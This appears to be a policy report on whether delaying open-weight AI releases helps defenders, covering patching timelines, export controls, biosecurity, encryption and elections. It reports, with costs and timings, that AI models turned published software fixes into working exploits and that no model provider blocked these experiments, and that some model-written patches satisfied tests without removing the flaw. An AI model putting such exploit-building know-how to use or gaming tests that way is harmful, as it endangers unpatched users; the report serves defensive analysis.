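A government could delay every developer under its authority by requiring a safety assessment before release. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risks of certain advanced models, but The Next Web reports that it doesn't yet cover open models. Tech Policy Press published an argument for including them, on the grounds that developers of open and closed models should both have to reduce foreseeable risks. In August, the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models, according to Axios.

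Including American open-weight models in a delay would probably add no time at present, because Chinese companies publish comparable models first. The best American models trailed the best Chinese ones by about three months on the index that Raschka used, so American developers are in the position of Gamma in the example. An article in Just Security also warns that shutting down American open-weight development would push governments, universities and small companies towards Chinese models without slowing Chinese progress.

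The Chinese government could do much more to lengthen delays, because the developers closest to publication are in its jurisdiction. Graham Webster, a China specialist at Stanford University, notes that China's AI rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse. But Z.ai's hold shows that a Chinese company can publicly justify a delay on safety grounds. A two-week review of each new model would go only modestly beyond what Z.ai has already done.

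Amodei has proposed legislation that would go further by letting a federal standards centre decide when AI companies must pause training. This would change when models are ready, as well as when developers release them. But an American pause, like an American review, would not cover developers in other countries unless those countries joined it.

#### Export controls

Export controls can quickly cut off access to a closed model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a directive the US Commerce Department issued on 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide.

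Nobody can switch off a published model like that. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that a US export rule issued by the Biden administration in January 2025 covered some closed weights but exempted any that a developer had made public. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. A control that applied before publication could delay an American developer, but a Chinese company publishing its own model in China doesn't need an American export licence.

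Controls on advanced chips might also slow that company down. With less computing power, it may take longer to match a closed model, which would lengthen the existing lag without requiring any developer to agree to wait. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if governments apply them at the right points. By contrast, Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that governments should abandon export controls that miss their aims and have serious side effects. The short lags of 2026 suggest that the existing chip controls have added months at most, though the lags might have been even shorter without them.

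The US government could also threaten to punish developers after they publish. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described sanctions as "on the table", Lawfare reports. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models. The threat of sanctions might persuade a company with American customers to delay release if waiting would spare it, but would give it no reason to wait if it would be sanctioned anyway.

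#### Limits on distillation

A closed developer can try to stop rivals from training on its model's outputs by verifying its customers' identities, looking for accounts that send suspiciously many requests, and showing users less of the model's reasoning. These measures don't need a foreign government's cooperation. If they work, rivals will be ready to publish later, which lengthens the existing lag and leaves room for a longer deliberate delay.

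Blocking access to closed models' outputs would do less to slow a developer like Z.ai, which relied heavily on practice on tasks to train GLM-5.3. Z.ai used AI agents to build large numbers of training environments, and a separate grading agent to check that each task was solvable and then score the model's attempts. At most, the block might have given Z.ai a weaker model to start from.

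## What can software defenders finish in months?

A software maker with plenty of staff can find and fix hundreds of flaws within a few months. Volunteers who maintain free software get through their backlogs much more slowly, and a fix doesn't protect users until it is installed.

Defenders deal with a software flaw in five steps. Someone finds the flaw, someone confirms that it is real and new, a programmer writes a fix, the software's maker ships it in an update, and every user installs the update. AI has sped up the first step much more than the other four.

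### Finding and confirming flaws

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 searched the Firefox browser's code for vulnerabilities in early 2026. The model reported a serious memory flaw after twenty minutes. While the researchers were checking and submitting that flaw, it produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. In two weeks it found 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025.

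Claude Mythos Preview worked faster still. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the programme's partners, about 50 organisations, found 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in a month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. It had found 23,019 suspected flaws in them by 22 May and 37,966 by 2 November.

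People then have to check what the models find. Anthropic and six outside security firms try to reproduce each suspected flaw, judge how serious it is and look for an existing fix. By late May they had assessed 1,752 of the suspected open-source flaws that the model had rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% were confirmed as high or critical.

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October the company had more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and had reviewed about 6,000 of them in six months. At that rate, reviewing the other 23,000 would take nearly two more years, even if the models found no more.

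Anthropic can skip this check by sending raw findings to maintainers who ask for them, and it has sent nearly 5,000 reports this way. The maintainers then have to check them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) describes what happened at curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Of 34 reports, curl's developers rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and had yet to assess the other nine.

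Claude's severity ratings don't help maintainers much in deciding which reports to read first. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws scored by both Claude and the maintainers as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched by the time Anthropic reported them, so slow checking wastes some of the work of finding flaws.

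### Writing the fixes

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. It usually fixed 20 to 30 a month in 2025, rising to between 60 and 70 in February and March 2026, according to a chart in Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Mythos Preview found 271 of the April bugs, and Mozilla fixed all 271 in a single release, Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity.

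More than 100 people contributed code to this effort, and much of the preparation came earlier. After Anthropic sent its first reports in February, Mozilla built a system around its existing testing tools that required a model to back up each suspected bug with a test that triggered it. Mozilla also connected the system to its process for removing duplicates, assigning bugs and shipping fixes. It built all this with older, publicly available models, so it could switch to Mythos Preview as soon as it got access. An organisation that starts building such a system only when a new model arrives will use up part of its adaptation time before it fixes anything.

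Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote in April that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026). But in November, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported that a model from another company, OpenAI, had found 81 new flaws in the browser. This is far fewer than the earlier 271, which may mean that Firefox is running out of flaws that models can find, or that OpenAI searched less thoroughly.

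Open-source projects have moved much more slowly. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes a November review by Garrity, of VulnCheck, of Anthropic's public ledger of the flaws it has found in these projects. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn findings, the ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers and had yet to report 193.

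This makes Project Glasswing look less effective than it is. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger omits repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products, so the 217 fixes shouldn't be compared with the 10,000 flaws that partners found. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 open-source flaws with a published fix, a higher count because it includes flaws that maintainers repaired without replying to the report.

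Maintainers were apparently fixing flaws that the ledger didn't record as fixed. The ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and early November, which is VulnCheck's most damaging figure, but the dashboard's total rose from 421 to 629 over roughly the same period, or about 100 a month.

Even so, 100 fixes a month is slow when Anthropic has sent 5,087 reports to 680 projects. At that pace, fixing the rest would take more than three years. The real backlog is probably smaller, since some reports will turn out to be mistaken, as many of curl's did. The number of reports in the ledger also more than doubled between September and November, so maintainers may not have had long to look at the newest ones.

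Most of the delay in patching seems to come from waiting for maintainers to get to a report. Anthropic found in the spring that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, yet by 22 May maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies fixing their own code were not held up this way and used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

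Checking findings carefully before reporting them may also help. In KIberblick's small AI-assisted search, someone verifies every finding before a maintainer sees it. KIberblick has reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, which have fixed 80% of them. That rate is much better than Anthropic's, though a search this small doesn't overwhelm maintainers.

Models can find flaws and write fixes for them, but the fixes are not always reliable. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, security researchers at the password-manager company 1Password, tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious and complicated vulnerabilities. They counted a fix as successful only if it closed every known route of attack and left the program's other behaviour unchanged. The models rarely managed this. They often closed some routes and missed others, or added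 code that satisfied the tests without removing the underlying mistake.

Six difficult cases provide little evidence about simple bugs. Ben Asher and colleagues found that a model wrote much better patches when it could check automatically that the flaw was gone and the program still worked. Mozilla already had such tests. A volunteer project with few tests would need to write more first, and would still need someone who knows the code to review the patches.

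### Shipping and installing them

A software fix has to wait for the next release. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages. The median fix reached users 19 days after it appeared in Mozilla's public code. Mozilla has since gone from monthly to roughly weekly minor releases.

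Microsoft ships most of its fixes once a month, and the batches have grown sharply. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that the October release had more fixes than Microsoft issued in all of 2020, its previous record year. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports another 1,093 fixes in November, which brought the year's total above 5,100. A year earlier, Microsoft was averaging about 100 a month. Microsoft credits AI with much of the increase.

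How quickly people install these updates depends on who manages their computers. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that updates a company's machines automatically, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of them and forces a restart on day 11. Most organisations are much slower. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days, even for flaws that attackers are known to have used.

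Most attacks start sooner than that. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites the security firm Rapid7 for the figure in its title. A company at the Moody's median would still be exposed for about eleven weeks after most of those attacks had begun.

Some equipment can't be updated as soon as a fix is ready. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about old industrial software, and Xiao and colleagues add medical devices and internet-connected appliances, which may have to wait for a fixed maintenance window. An engineer may also have to visit a remote pumping station to update its controller. There are no good figures for how long all this takes, but the maintenance schedule alone can cause a long delay. If a factory stops its machinery only once a year, in March, a fix that arrives in April has to wait eleven months.

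### How a published fix can help attackers

Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what a fix changed, and the change often reveals the flaw. Users who haven't installed the fix are then easier to attack than they were before it was published. Security researchers call the time between a fix's publication and its installation the patch gap.

Scarce experts used to need a long time to work out an attack from a software fix. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used, and many computers were still unpatched.

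Xiao and colleagues tested how much AI models shorten this work. Mythos Preview produced eight working exploits from the 18 Firefox fixes, the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 produced two. The exploits ran against the JavaScript engine alone, so an attacker would still have needed a way past the sandbox, which keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer.

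Keeping the source code secret gave only limited protection. The same researchers gave Mythos Preview 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code Microsoft doesn't publish. The model built 8 exploits that let an ordinary user take full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. On Autopatch's usual schedule, it would have finished all 8 before any of the computers received the update.

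By October, an open-weight model could do similar work. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of GLM-5.3 on Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), Mozilla describes such fixes as ordinary improvements, but the model identified which changes mattered for security. It built a working attack on all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read a file on the visitor's computer.

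Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. These figures exclude most of the preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work altogether. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 159. That fix should make later attacks harder. Epoch AI spent a similar amount on Google's Chrome browser but didn't succeed.

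Neither Z.ai nor any other provider of the model blocked the experiments. Withholding a model's weights while selling access to it may therefore not prevent this kind of attack, unless the seller's safeguards work better than these providers' did.

The two studies complicate the case for giving defenders a head start. Doing half the repair work does not necessarily prevent half the harm, because a fix that has reached only half of users protects them but makes the other half easier to attack. This mattered less when few attackers could turn a fix into an exploit. Now that attackers can download a model to do it, the fixes that software makers publish just before an open release may be the most dangerous, because so few people will have installed them.

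Software makers can reduce the danger without waiting for everyone to install updates faster. Ament and colleagues suggest keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. They doubt that weekly releases are fast enough, since the model needed less than two days. Software makers can also make whole groups of flaws harmless. Mozilla examined records of its models' attempts to break out of Firefox's sandbox and found that many had failed because of a change it made to the browser's design months or years earlier. It had made that change after human researchers escaped in a similar way. Xiao and colleagues recommend more changes of this kind, including rewriting critical parts of programs in languages, such as Rust, that prevent many memory errors.

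### The cost of haste

An update can break the system it is meant to protect, and people in a hurry test less. On 17 November 2026, a network that the US National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified communication went offline. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed patching, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026). AI had helped to uncover serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and Clayton said some systems failed to "come back up" after the urgent updates that followed. The NSA said only that the network had gone down during scheduled maintenance, which is compatible with Clayton's account.

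The evidence about other outages that month is weaker. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner who linked botched patches to disruption at banks as well as the NSA. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers a report that the banks themselves had made the same link. JPMorgan Chase publicly mentioned only a software bug. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, but it didn't disclose the fix's purpose and said AI wasn't the cause.

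Still, the people who install updates are under pressure. Forlini reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws that Mythos had exposed. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a nonprofit, told Forlini that security teams don't always have time to test every update fully. He compares the disruption to closing a cracked bridge for repairs rather than letting it collapse. He expects the number of new flaws to peak and then fall.

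Extra time before an open release can therefore help defenders install fixes more safely, as well as install more of them. A hospital with a month to test an update is less likely to accidentally shut down its own systems than one with a weekend. Where a failed update could stop medical equipment or cut off electricity, avoiding such a failure may matter as much as installing the fix sooner.

Organisations can also save time by ignoring most flaws at first. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) found that real attacks concentrate on a small group of flaws, and advises defenders to consider how exposed a system is and how far an attack could spread. VulnCheck knew of attacks using only 2 of the 442 published vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic.

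But it may be getting harder to guess which flaws attackers will use. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's study as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and turned one with the lowest rating into a complete exploit. A system's exposure to the internet is probably a safer guide than how hard it is to attack, because models are making difficult attacks easier.

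### What fits into the time available

Defenders had 143 days before GLM-5.3's weights came out, and typical durations give a rough idea of how much they could have finished. A maintainer who promptly addresses a serious flaw needs about 14 days to fix it. Shipping the fix takes another 19 days if the software is released like Firefox, and the median organisation installs it 87 days after that. The total is 120 days, so the fix would have reached the median organisation in time only if the maintainer learned of the flaw in the first 23 days.

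Without Z.ai's two-week hold, that cutoff would have been day 9. The extra two weeks could cover thousands more reported flaws, at the rate Glasswing's partners were finding them. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the durations come from different kinds of software and organisations presumably install fixes for flaws under attack sooner than other fixes.

Organisations could gain more time by installing updates faster. Autopatch's 11-day schedule would cut the total from 120 days to 44, so a fix could arrive in time for any flaw reported in the first 99 days. The 76 days gained are more than five times the length of Z.ai's hold.

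For a factory that stops once a year, when it stops matters more than how long the work takes. A six-month delay has an even chance of including the stop, and a two-week delay about one in 26. To help these factories, a developer would have to announce the release date early enough for them to plan an extra stop.

For each task, the table gives the shortest period (two weeks, six months or two years) in which defenders should be able to finish it. Entries marked "evidence" are based on a measured time or a completed case, though other organisations may be slower. Entries marked "judgement" are based on extrapolation or general reasoning about the work.

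| Defensive task | Fits into | Basis | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find about 20 flaws in one large program | Two weeks | Evidence | Opus 4.6 found 22 in Firefox in that time |
| Write a fix for one serious flaw | Two weeks | Evidence | Average for flaws that Mythos Preview found by May 2026 |
| Install a fix on centrally managed office computers | Two weeks | Evidence | Autopatch forces a restart on day 11 |
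| Fix several hundred flaws in one program with a large paid team | Six months | Evidence | Mozilla went from its first AI reports to 423 fixes a month between February and April |
| Install a fix for a flaw under attack at the median organisation | Six months | Evidence | Moody's found a median of 87 days |
| Move a product from monthly to weekly updates | Six months | Judgement | Mozilla has done it, but Firefox updates itself |
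| Check the open-source flaws that models had found by October 2026 | Two years | Judgement | About 23,000 remained, and people were checking 1,000 a month |
| Fix the open-source flaws already reported | Two years, with more help for maintainers | Judgement | The pace of autumn 2026 would take more than three years |
| Install a fix on machinery that stops once a year | Two years | Judgement | Allows for one missed stop |
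| Rewrite one critical component in a memory-safe language | Two years | Judgement | Depends heavily on the component's size and the available staff |

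## Which kinds of adaptation take years?

Building stockpiles, developing new kinds of medicine, replacing encryption and changing how elections work usually take from two years to more than ten. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months at hacking, and Z.ai's delay in releasing GLM-5.3 added only two weeks. Defenders therefore can't finish most of this work before a capability spreads.

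The fact that some adaptation takes years can be used to argue either against a short delay or for one. A short delay may be worthless if defenders will be nowhere near ready when it ends. But if they start work when they foresee the capability, each added month could still leave people better protected on the day of release. Which conclusion is right depends on whether anyone has started the work and whether it protects people when half-finished.

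### Why biology has no quick repair

Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* calls Project Glasswing's approach "uniquely effective" against hacking, because defenders can use a model to fix software flaws almost as readily as to find them. It suggests that other risks may need different responses. A model that is good at virology can help design a vaccine, but people still have to test, manufacture and deliver it.

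Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, argue that AI speeds up biological attack much more than defence, because AI tools for biology may keep improving as fast as computing does, while the physical infrastructure that protects people from disease does not. They sort the defences into four layers: delaying an attack, detecting it, withstanding it and combating the disease. Only the first layer requires restricting anyone's access to a capability or a material.

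Toner thought the adaptation buffer for biology had opened by 2025, and developers' warnings that year support this. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reports that Anthropic took new precautions with Claude 4 in May because of the risk that it could help people create biological and nuclear threats. In June, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) predicted that the company's coming models would reach its "High" level, meaning they could meaningfully help novices with basic training create a biological or chemical threat. OpenAI also called for defences outside AI models, such as earlier detection of new pathogens.

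The first such model arrived within weeks. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that OpenAI classified ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as "High" in biology. If open-weight models trailed in biology by as much as they do in hacking, one would have matched ChatGPT Agent between November 2025 and February 2026. SaferAI's biology tests of GLM-5.2 are consistent with this, though there is little other evidence.

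The buffer for that first level of ability has therefore probably ended, so a delay could now help only with later models, including ones that assist trained biologists. OpenAI's classification was a precaution, so it doesn't show that novices can now make a weapon with a downloaded model.

### How long do biological defences take?

#### Protective equipment

A good respirator, a close-fitting mask, works against any airborne pathogen, so governments can buy respirators without knowing what the threat will be. US health officials estimated in early 2020 that a severe pandemic would require about 3.5 billion. The national stockpile held fewer than 20 million at the time. By January 2022 it held more than 750 million, a net gain of roughly 32 million a month. At that pace, reaching 3.5 billion would take about nine years.

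A government buying in a calm year might well do better, because in 2020 hospitals were competing for the same supplies. Reusable respirators would also shorten the job, since each can replace many disposable ones. But stockpiles need upkeep, because disposable respirators typically expire after about five years. The US government offered 400 million of its respirators to the public in early 2022. Unless officials have replaced them, the ones bought in 2020 and 2021 are now at or near the end of their shelf life.

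Stockpiling can be slow even when the product already exists. Gavi's *How a new global mpox vaccine stockpile could help the world respond* (2026) reported the launch of a global stockpile in September 2026. Regulators had approved an mpox vaccine years earlier, and the World Health Organization (WHO) had declared its second mpox emergency in August 2024.

#### Disease detection

The US programme that monitors wastewater for viruses began in September 2020 and took roughly two years to reach 1,000 sampling sites. It had emergency funding and was testing for a known virus. A network that could detect an unfamiliar engineered pathogen would have to sequence much more of the genetic material in each sample, which costs more and produces data that take longer to interpret.

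Many countries still lack much simpler systems. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS) tracks how prepared the world is for a pandemic. Its *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026) concluded that the 2025 outbreaks, which included Ebola, Marburg and measles, had exposed persistent weaknesses in early detection.

#### Vaccines and the 100 Days Mission

After COVID-19, governments and drug companies adopted the 100 Days Mission. Its goal is to have, within 100 days of a declared pandemic threat, accurate rapid tests, a first set of treatments, and a vaccine that has emergency authorisation and is ready for production at scale. If this worked, the response to a new virus would fit within a four-month lag.

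IPPS's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) says that the 100-day target "is not yet achievable in many areas". Only three vaccine candidates for the mission's priority diseases had moved to a later phase of trials since the previous year's assessment. Research funding for those diseases, excluding COVID-19 and two newly added viruses, fell by 29% in the 2024 financial year, and funding for Ebola fell by 37%.

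An Ebola outbreak tested the system four months later. On 15 May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak caused by the Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Zaire virus. Existing Ebola vaccines were made for Zaire, and none was approved for Bundibugyo.

*100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) describes the response. Lurie and Kelland work at CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development and awarded money for three vaccines within two weeks of the international emergency declaration. The Serum Institute of India took 14 days to make enough of the active ingredient of Oxford University's vaccine for the first trials. Volunteers received the first experimental doses 80 days after the first reported case, less than half the time this took in the West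 African epidemic of 2014 to 2016.

At the 100-day mark, the vaccines were still in early safety trials. On 4 November, expert groups recommended that two of them join a trial testing whether vaccines prevent the disease, according to WHO's *Two new candidate vaccines to join Ebola trial as treatment research advances* (2026). CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) reports that Oxford's vaccine joined on 30 November. That was 199 days after the outbreak was declared, about twice as long as the 100 Days Mission allows for the whole process. By then the DRC had confirmed 12,366 cases and 6,082 deaths, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026).

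Scientists had known about the Bundibugyo virus since 2007, so for most of the years without a vaccine, hardly anyone was funding one. Once the money came, the first human doses were given less than three months after the first reported case. Oxford had a head start because it reused the technology from its COVID-19 vaccine, and CEPI had already made arrangements with laboratories, trial experts and manufacturers. For a virus already identified as a threat, and with technology like this available, much of the early work could therefore fit into a four-month lag.

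Most of the later work can't be done in advance. To show that a vaccine prevents a disease, researchers usually have to test it where the disease is spreading, and before an attack it isn't spreading anywhere. US regulators can sometimes accept evidence from animals instead. Otherwise, the most defenders can do before an attack is complete the safety trials and store some doses. For Bundibugyo, this preparation might have let the efficacy trial start in the first month or two of the outbreak instead of the seventh.

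Vaccines prepared in this way also protect only against the viruses someone chose to prepare for. Covering each dangerous family of viruses takes much longer. CEPI (2026) has a plan that runs from 2027 to 2031, and in September Norway and the UK together pledged up to $240 million towards it. In August, CEPI had needed another $128 million in emergency funding for its Bundibugyo vaccines alone.

#### Broad-spectrum treatments

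With a drug that worked against many viruses, defenders would not have to guess which one an attacker will use. But a new drug commonly takes ten years or more to go from discovery to approval, and most candidates fail. IPPS found that funding had been cut more steeply for treatments than for any other part of pandemic research, and that companies had dropped several candidates because outbreaks had faded or business plans had changed.

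A new Therapeutics Development Coalition was supposed to begin work in 2026. IPPS suggested it start with trial projects on two families of viruses and develop its case for investment by the end of the year. A programme at that stage is years away from producing a drug hospitals could use.

### What have governments done since the warnings?

The US government had less biosecurity capacity for much of the period after the warnings than before them. At the end of Joe Biden's presidency, a White House team of about 30 people worked on biological security, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*. The Trump administration cut the team, and at times nobody in the White House worked solely on biosecurity. It also closed the White House's pandemic office, then reopened it in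 spring 2026 after the Ebola outbreak began.

Research programmes that could have produced new defences also shrank. The US government closed its network of centres for discovering antiviral drugs. In August 2025, two months after OpenAI's warning, it ended 22 projects on mRNA, one of the fastest technologies for making new vaccines. IPPS lists the value of these cuts as $500 million, which is probably the contracts' maximum value. Since the US is among the top three funders for every disease that IPPS tracks, other countries could not easily fill the gap.

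Some work has moved forward. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA, one of several measures Toner suggested. The White House issued the policy in November 2026, 15 months after its own deadline, and it takes full effect in October 2027. The administration has also held briefings with OpenAI on biological risks, and a White House official told the Post that the administration had been developing policy for over a year. But in September, Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) still recommended that the White House restore its biodefence capacity and update its national strategies.

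International progress has been slow too. WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 after nearly three years of negotiation, but in January 2026 they were still negotiating the part on sharing pathogen samples and the benefits that come from them. Test developers need those samples, and IPPS calls access to them a major bottleneck.

OpenAI followed its warning with an action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, in June 2026. Two months earlier it had introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research, and the Post reports that OpenAI is working with the administration on using the model for biodefence. This gives some defenders better tools than the public has, but a better research model doesn't supply a stockpile of respirators.

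### Replacing the world's encryption

The move to quantum-resistant encryption is a planned response to a capability that people foresaw decades in advance. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break the kind of encryption that protects most internet traffic. Nobody is known to have built one, but an attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them once such a computer exists.

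NIST asked cryptographers for replacements in 2016 and published its first three standards in August 2024. Its draft plan from November 2024 would discourage the most common vulnerable methods after 2030 and forbid them after 2035. In March 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre set large organisations deadlines of 2028 for finding where they use vulnerable encryption, 2031 for the most urgent replacements and 2035 for the rest. The last of these deadlines is 19 years after NIST's request. The US government estimated in 2024 that its civilian agencies would spend about $7.1 billion on their own transition.

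Some of the work has gone quickly. Browser makers and large web companies changed how two computers agree on a secret key, and users received the change in ordinary updates. Cloudflare reported that the share of human web traffic protected this way rose from 29% to 52% during 2025. Digital signatures, which prove that a website or an update is genuine, had barely begun to change by then. Old industrial equipment may need new hardware.

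The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a test of whether an organisation has started replacing its encryption early enough. Let *x* be the number of years its data must stay secret, *y* the years it needs to replace the encryption, and *z* the years until someone has a quantum computer that can break the current encryption. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, some of the data will be exposed. A hospital that must keep its records private for 20 years and needs nine years to change its systems is too late unless such a computer is at least 29 years away.

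If the first company to build such a computer kept it to itself for seven months, that would add only seven months to *z*. In 2018, when NIST was still comparing designs, the extra time would have protected almost nobody. In 2025, it would have protected about another 15 percentage points of web traffic. The usefulness of a delay therefore depends heavily on when it falls in a long programme. At any stage, it would do nothing for messages that someone had already recorded.

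### Elections and public habits

Some kinds of adaptation don't involve building a product. Bernardi and colleagues discuss someone who uses AI to make fake recordings of politicians, or to target false stories at particular voters. The initial harm is that voters form false beliefs, for example about a candidate or where to vote. The eventual impact could be an election result that doesn't match what voters want, or a loss of trust in elections. Politicians may also dismiss real evidence against them as fake.

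Bernardi and colleagues again sort the responses into avoidance, defence and remedy. Governments could make election interference a crime, and social media platforms could require proof that an account belongs to a human. Public campaigns could teach people to judge what they see, and labels on photographs and videos could record where they came from. If manipulation succeeded anyway, an impartial investigation could establish what happened, and in extreme cases the government could rerun the election. Bernardi and colleagues offer these as examples and don't claim that each would work.

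Legislators can pass a law within months, but such laws take longer to spread and to survive in court. Texas passed the first US state law against political deepfakes in 2019, and more than half of the states had one only by 2025. California passed a broader law in seven months in 2024. A federal judge blocked most of it about two weeks after the governor signed it, and struck it down the following year because it restricted free speech. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the final text scheduled the duty to label deepfakes to begin in August 2026, more than five years later.

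Media practice has also changed slowly. Technology and media companies founded a coalition in 2021 to create a common label for the origin of images and video, but the label only helps voters if platforms keep it. In October 2025, when the technical standard had existed for more than three years, The Washington Post uploaded a labelled AI-generated video to eight large platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it wasn't real.

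Public habits can change quickly, but the change may not last. In 2020, the political scientist Andrew Guess and colleagues tested a short list of tips for spotting false news. The tips made Americans 26.5% better at telling mainstream headlines from false ones, and some of the improvement remained several weeks later. Among educated internet users in India, the gain was 17.5% and did not last. In a mostly rural part of northern India, they found no effect. A campaign just before an election could therefore be worthwhile, but officials would have to repeat it for each election.

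Remedying a harm can take less time than preventing it. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election over alleged manipulation on social media, and voters returned to the polls in May 2025. AI-made media wasn't the main issue, and many Romanians objected to the annulment, but the case shows that an election can be rerun in five months.

The value of a delay depends on whether it covers an election, just as for factories it depends on whether it covers yearly maintenance. If a country elects its president every four years, a six-month delay at a random time has a one in eight chance of covering polling day. If it does, the campaign takes place without the new capability. If it doesn't, the delay helps only to the extent that legislators, platforms and voters adapt in the meantime, and recent experience suggests they don't adapt much.

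It is too late for delaying open release to help with the fakes that Bernardi and colleagues describe. They noted in 2024 that tools for making convincing text, images and audio were already widely available, including as open models. The argument for delay could still apply to a model much more persuasive than today's.

### What can a few months add to years of work?

The table compares a lag of four to seven months with the time each adaptation needs. Most of the figures depend on work continuing at a pace already seen, and the time for a new drug is only a rough norm.

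| Adaptation | Time needed | What four to seven months could add |
|---|---|---|
| Respirators for a severe US pandemic | About 9 years at the 2020–22 pace | 130 to 220 million, or 4 to 6% of the need |
| National wastewater monitoring | About 2 years for 1,000 sites | 170 to 290 sites |
| First human doses of a vaccine for a named virus | Under 3 months with an existing technology | All of it |
| A new broad-spectrum drug | 10 years or more | At most 3 to 6% of the work, with nobody protected yet |
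| Quantum-resistant encryption | 19 years from request to final deadline | 8 to 15 percentage points of web traffic at the 2025 pace, and much less for signatures |
| Deepfake laws in most US states | About 6 years | Perhaps one state's law |

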